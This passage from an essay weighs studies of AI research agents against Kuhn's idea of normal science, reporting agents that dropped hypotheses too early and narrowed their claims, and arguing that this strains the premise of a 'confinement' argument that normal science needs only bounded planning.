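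Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults in rented computers. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, but the agents abandoned them after small, unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added qualifications and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. One researcher observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

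Neither question called for a new framework, though the agents' behaviour looks a little like that of a scientist who keeps adjusting a failing theory because no alternative is in sight. Both questions belonged to ordinary machine-learning research, and the original papers had answered them with accepted methods. The agents therefore failed at normal science, specifically at the parts that need judgement over several days, such as deciding what evidence would be enough and when to give up an approach.

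That is a problem for the first premise of the confinement argument, that normal science needs only bounded planning. A defender could reply that these questions were too open to count as puzzles, but then much of what scientists do within a framework isn't puzzle-solving either. An AI that did all of normal science well would then need some of the open-ended planning that confinement was meant to avoid.

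The study is limited because it covers only two questions, the graders knew an AI had written the papers, and some of the researchers already doubted that AI would soon automate AI research. The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but both models are older than Astra. They also disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their first ideas.

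The three sets of results fit Kuhn's categories only loosely:

| Research | Was the question precise? | Successes | Did a framework change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski and Bloom's official run with Astra | Yes | 2 of 68 | No |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Mostly | 372 of about 4,000, many unverified | None that anyone has identified |
| Kirgis and colleagues' two main runs | No | 0 of 2 | No |

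All of the clear successes are normal science by Kuhn's standards, although some are far more surprising than his word "puzzle" suggests. They seem to differ from the failures in how precisely someone had stated the question and how easily a computer could check the answer. The comparison is weak, because the failures came from a different field and from older models. It also includes no revolutionary science, so it cannot show whether the need for planning jumps when an AI has to replace a framework. A better comparison would give one model both precise and open-ended questions from the same field. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on a larger set of papers, which would at least show whether the failures come from the kind of question or from the age of the models.
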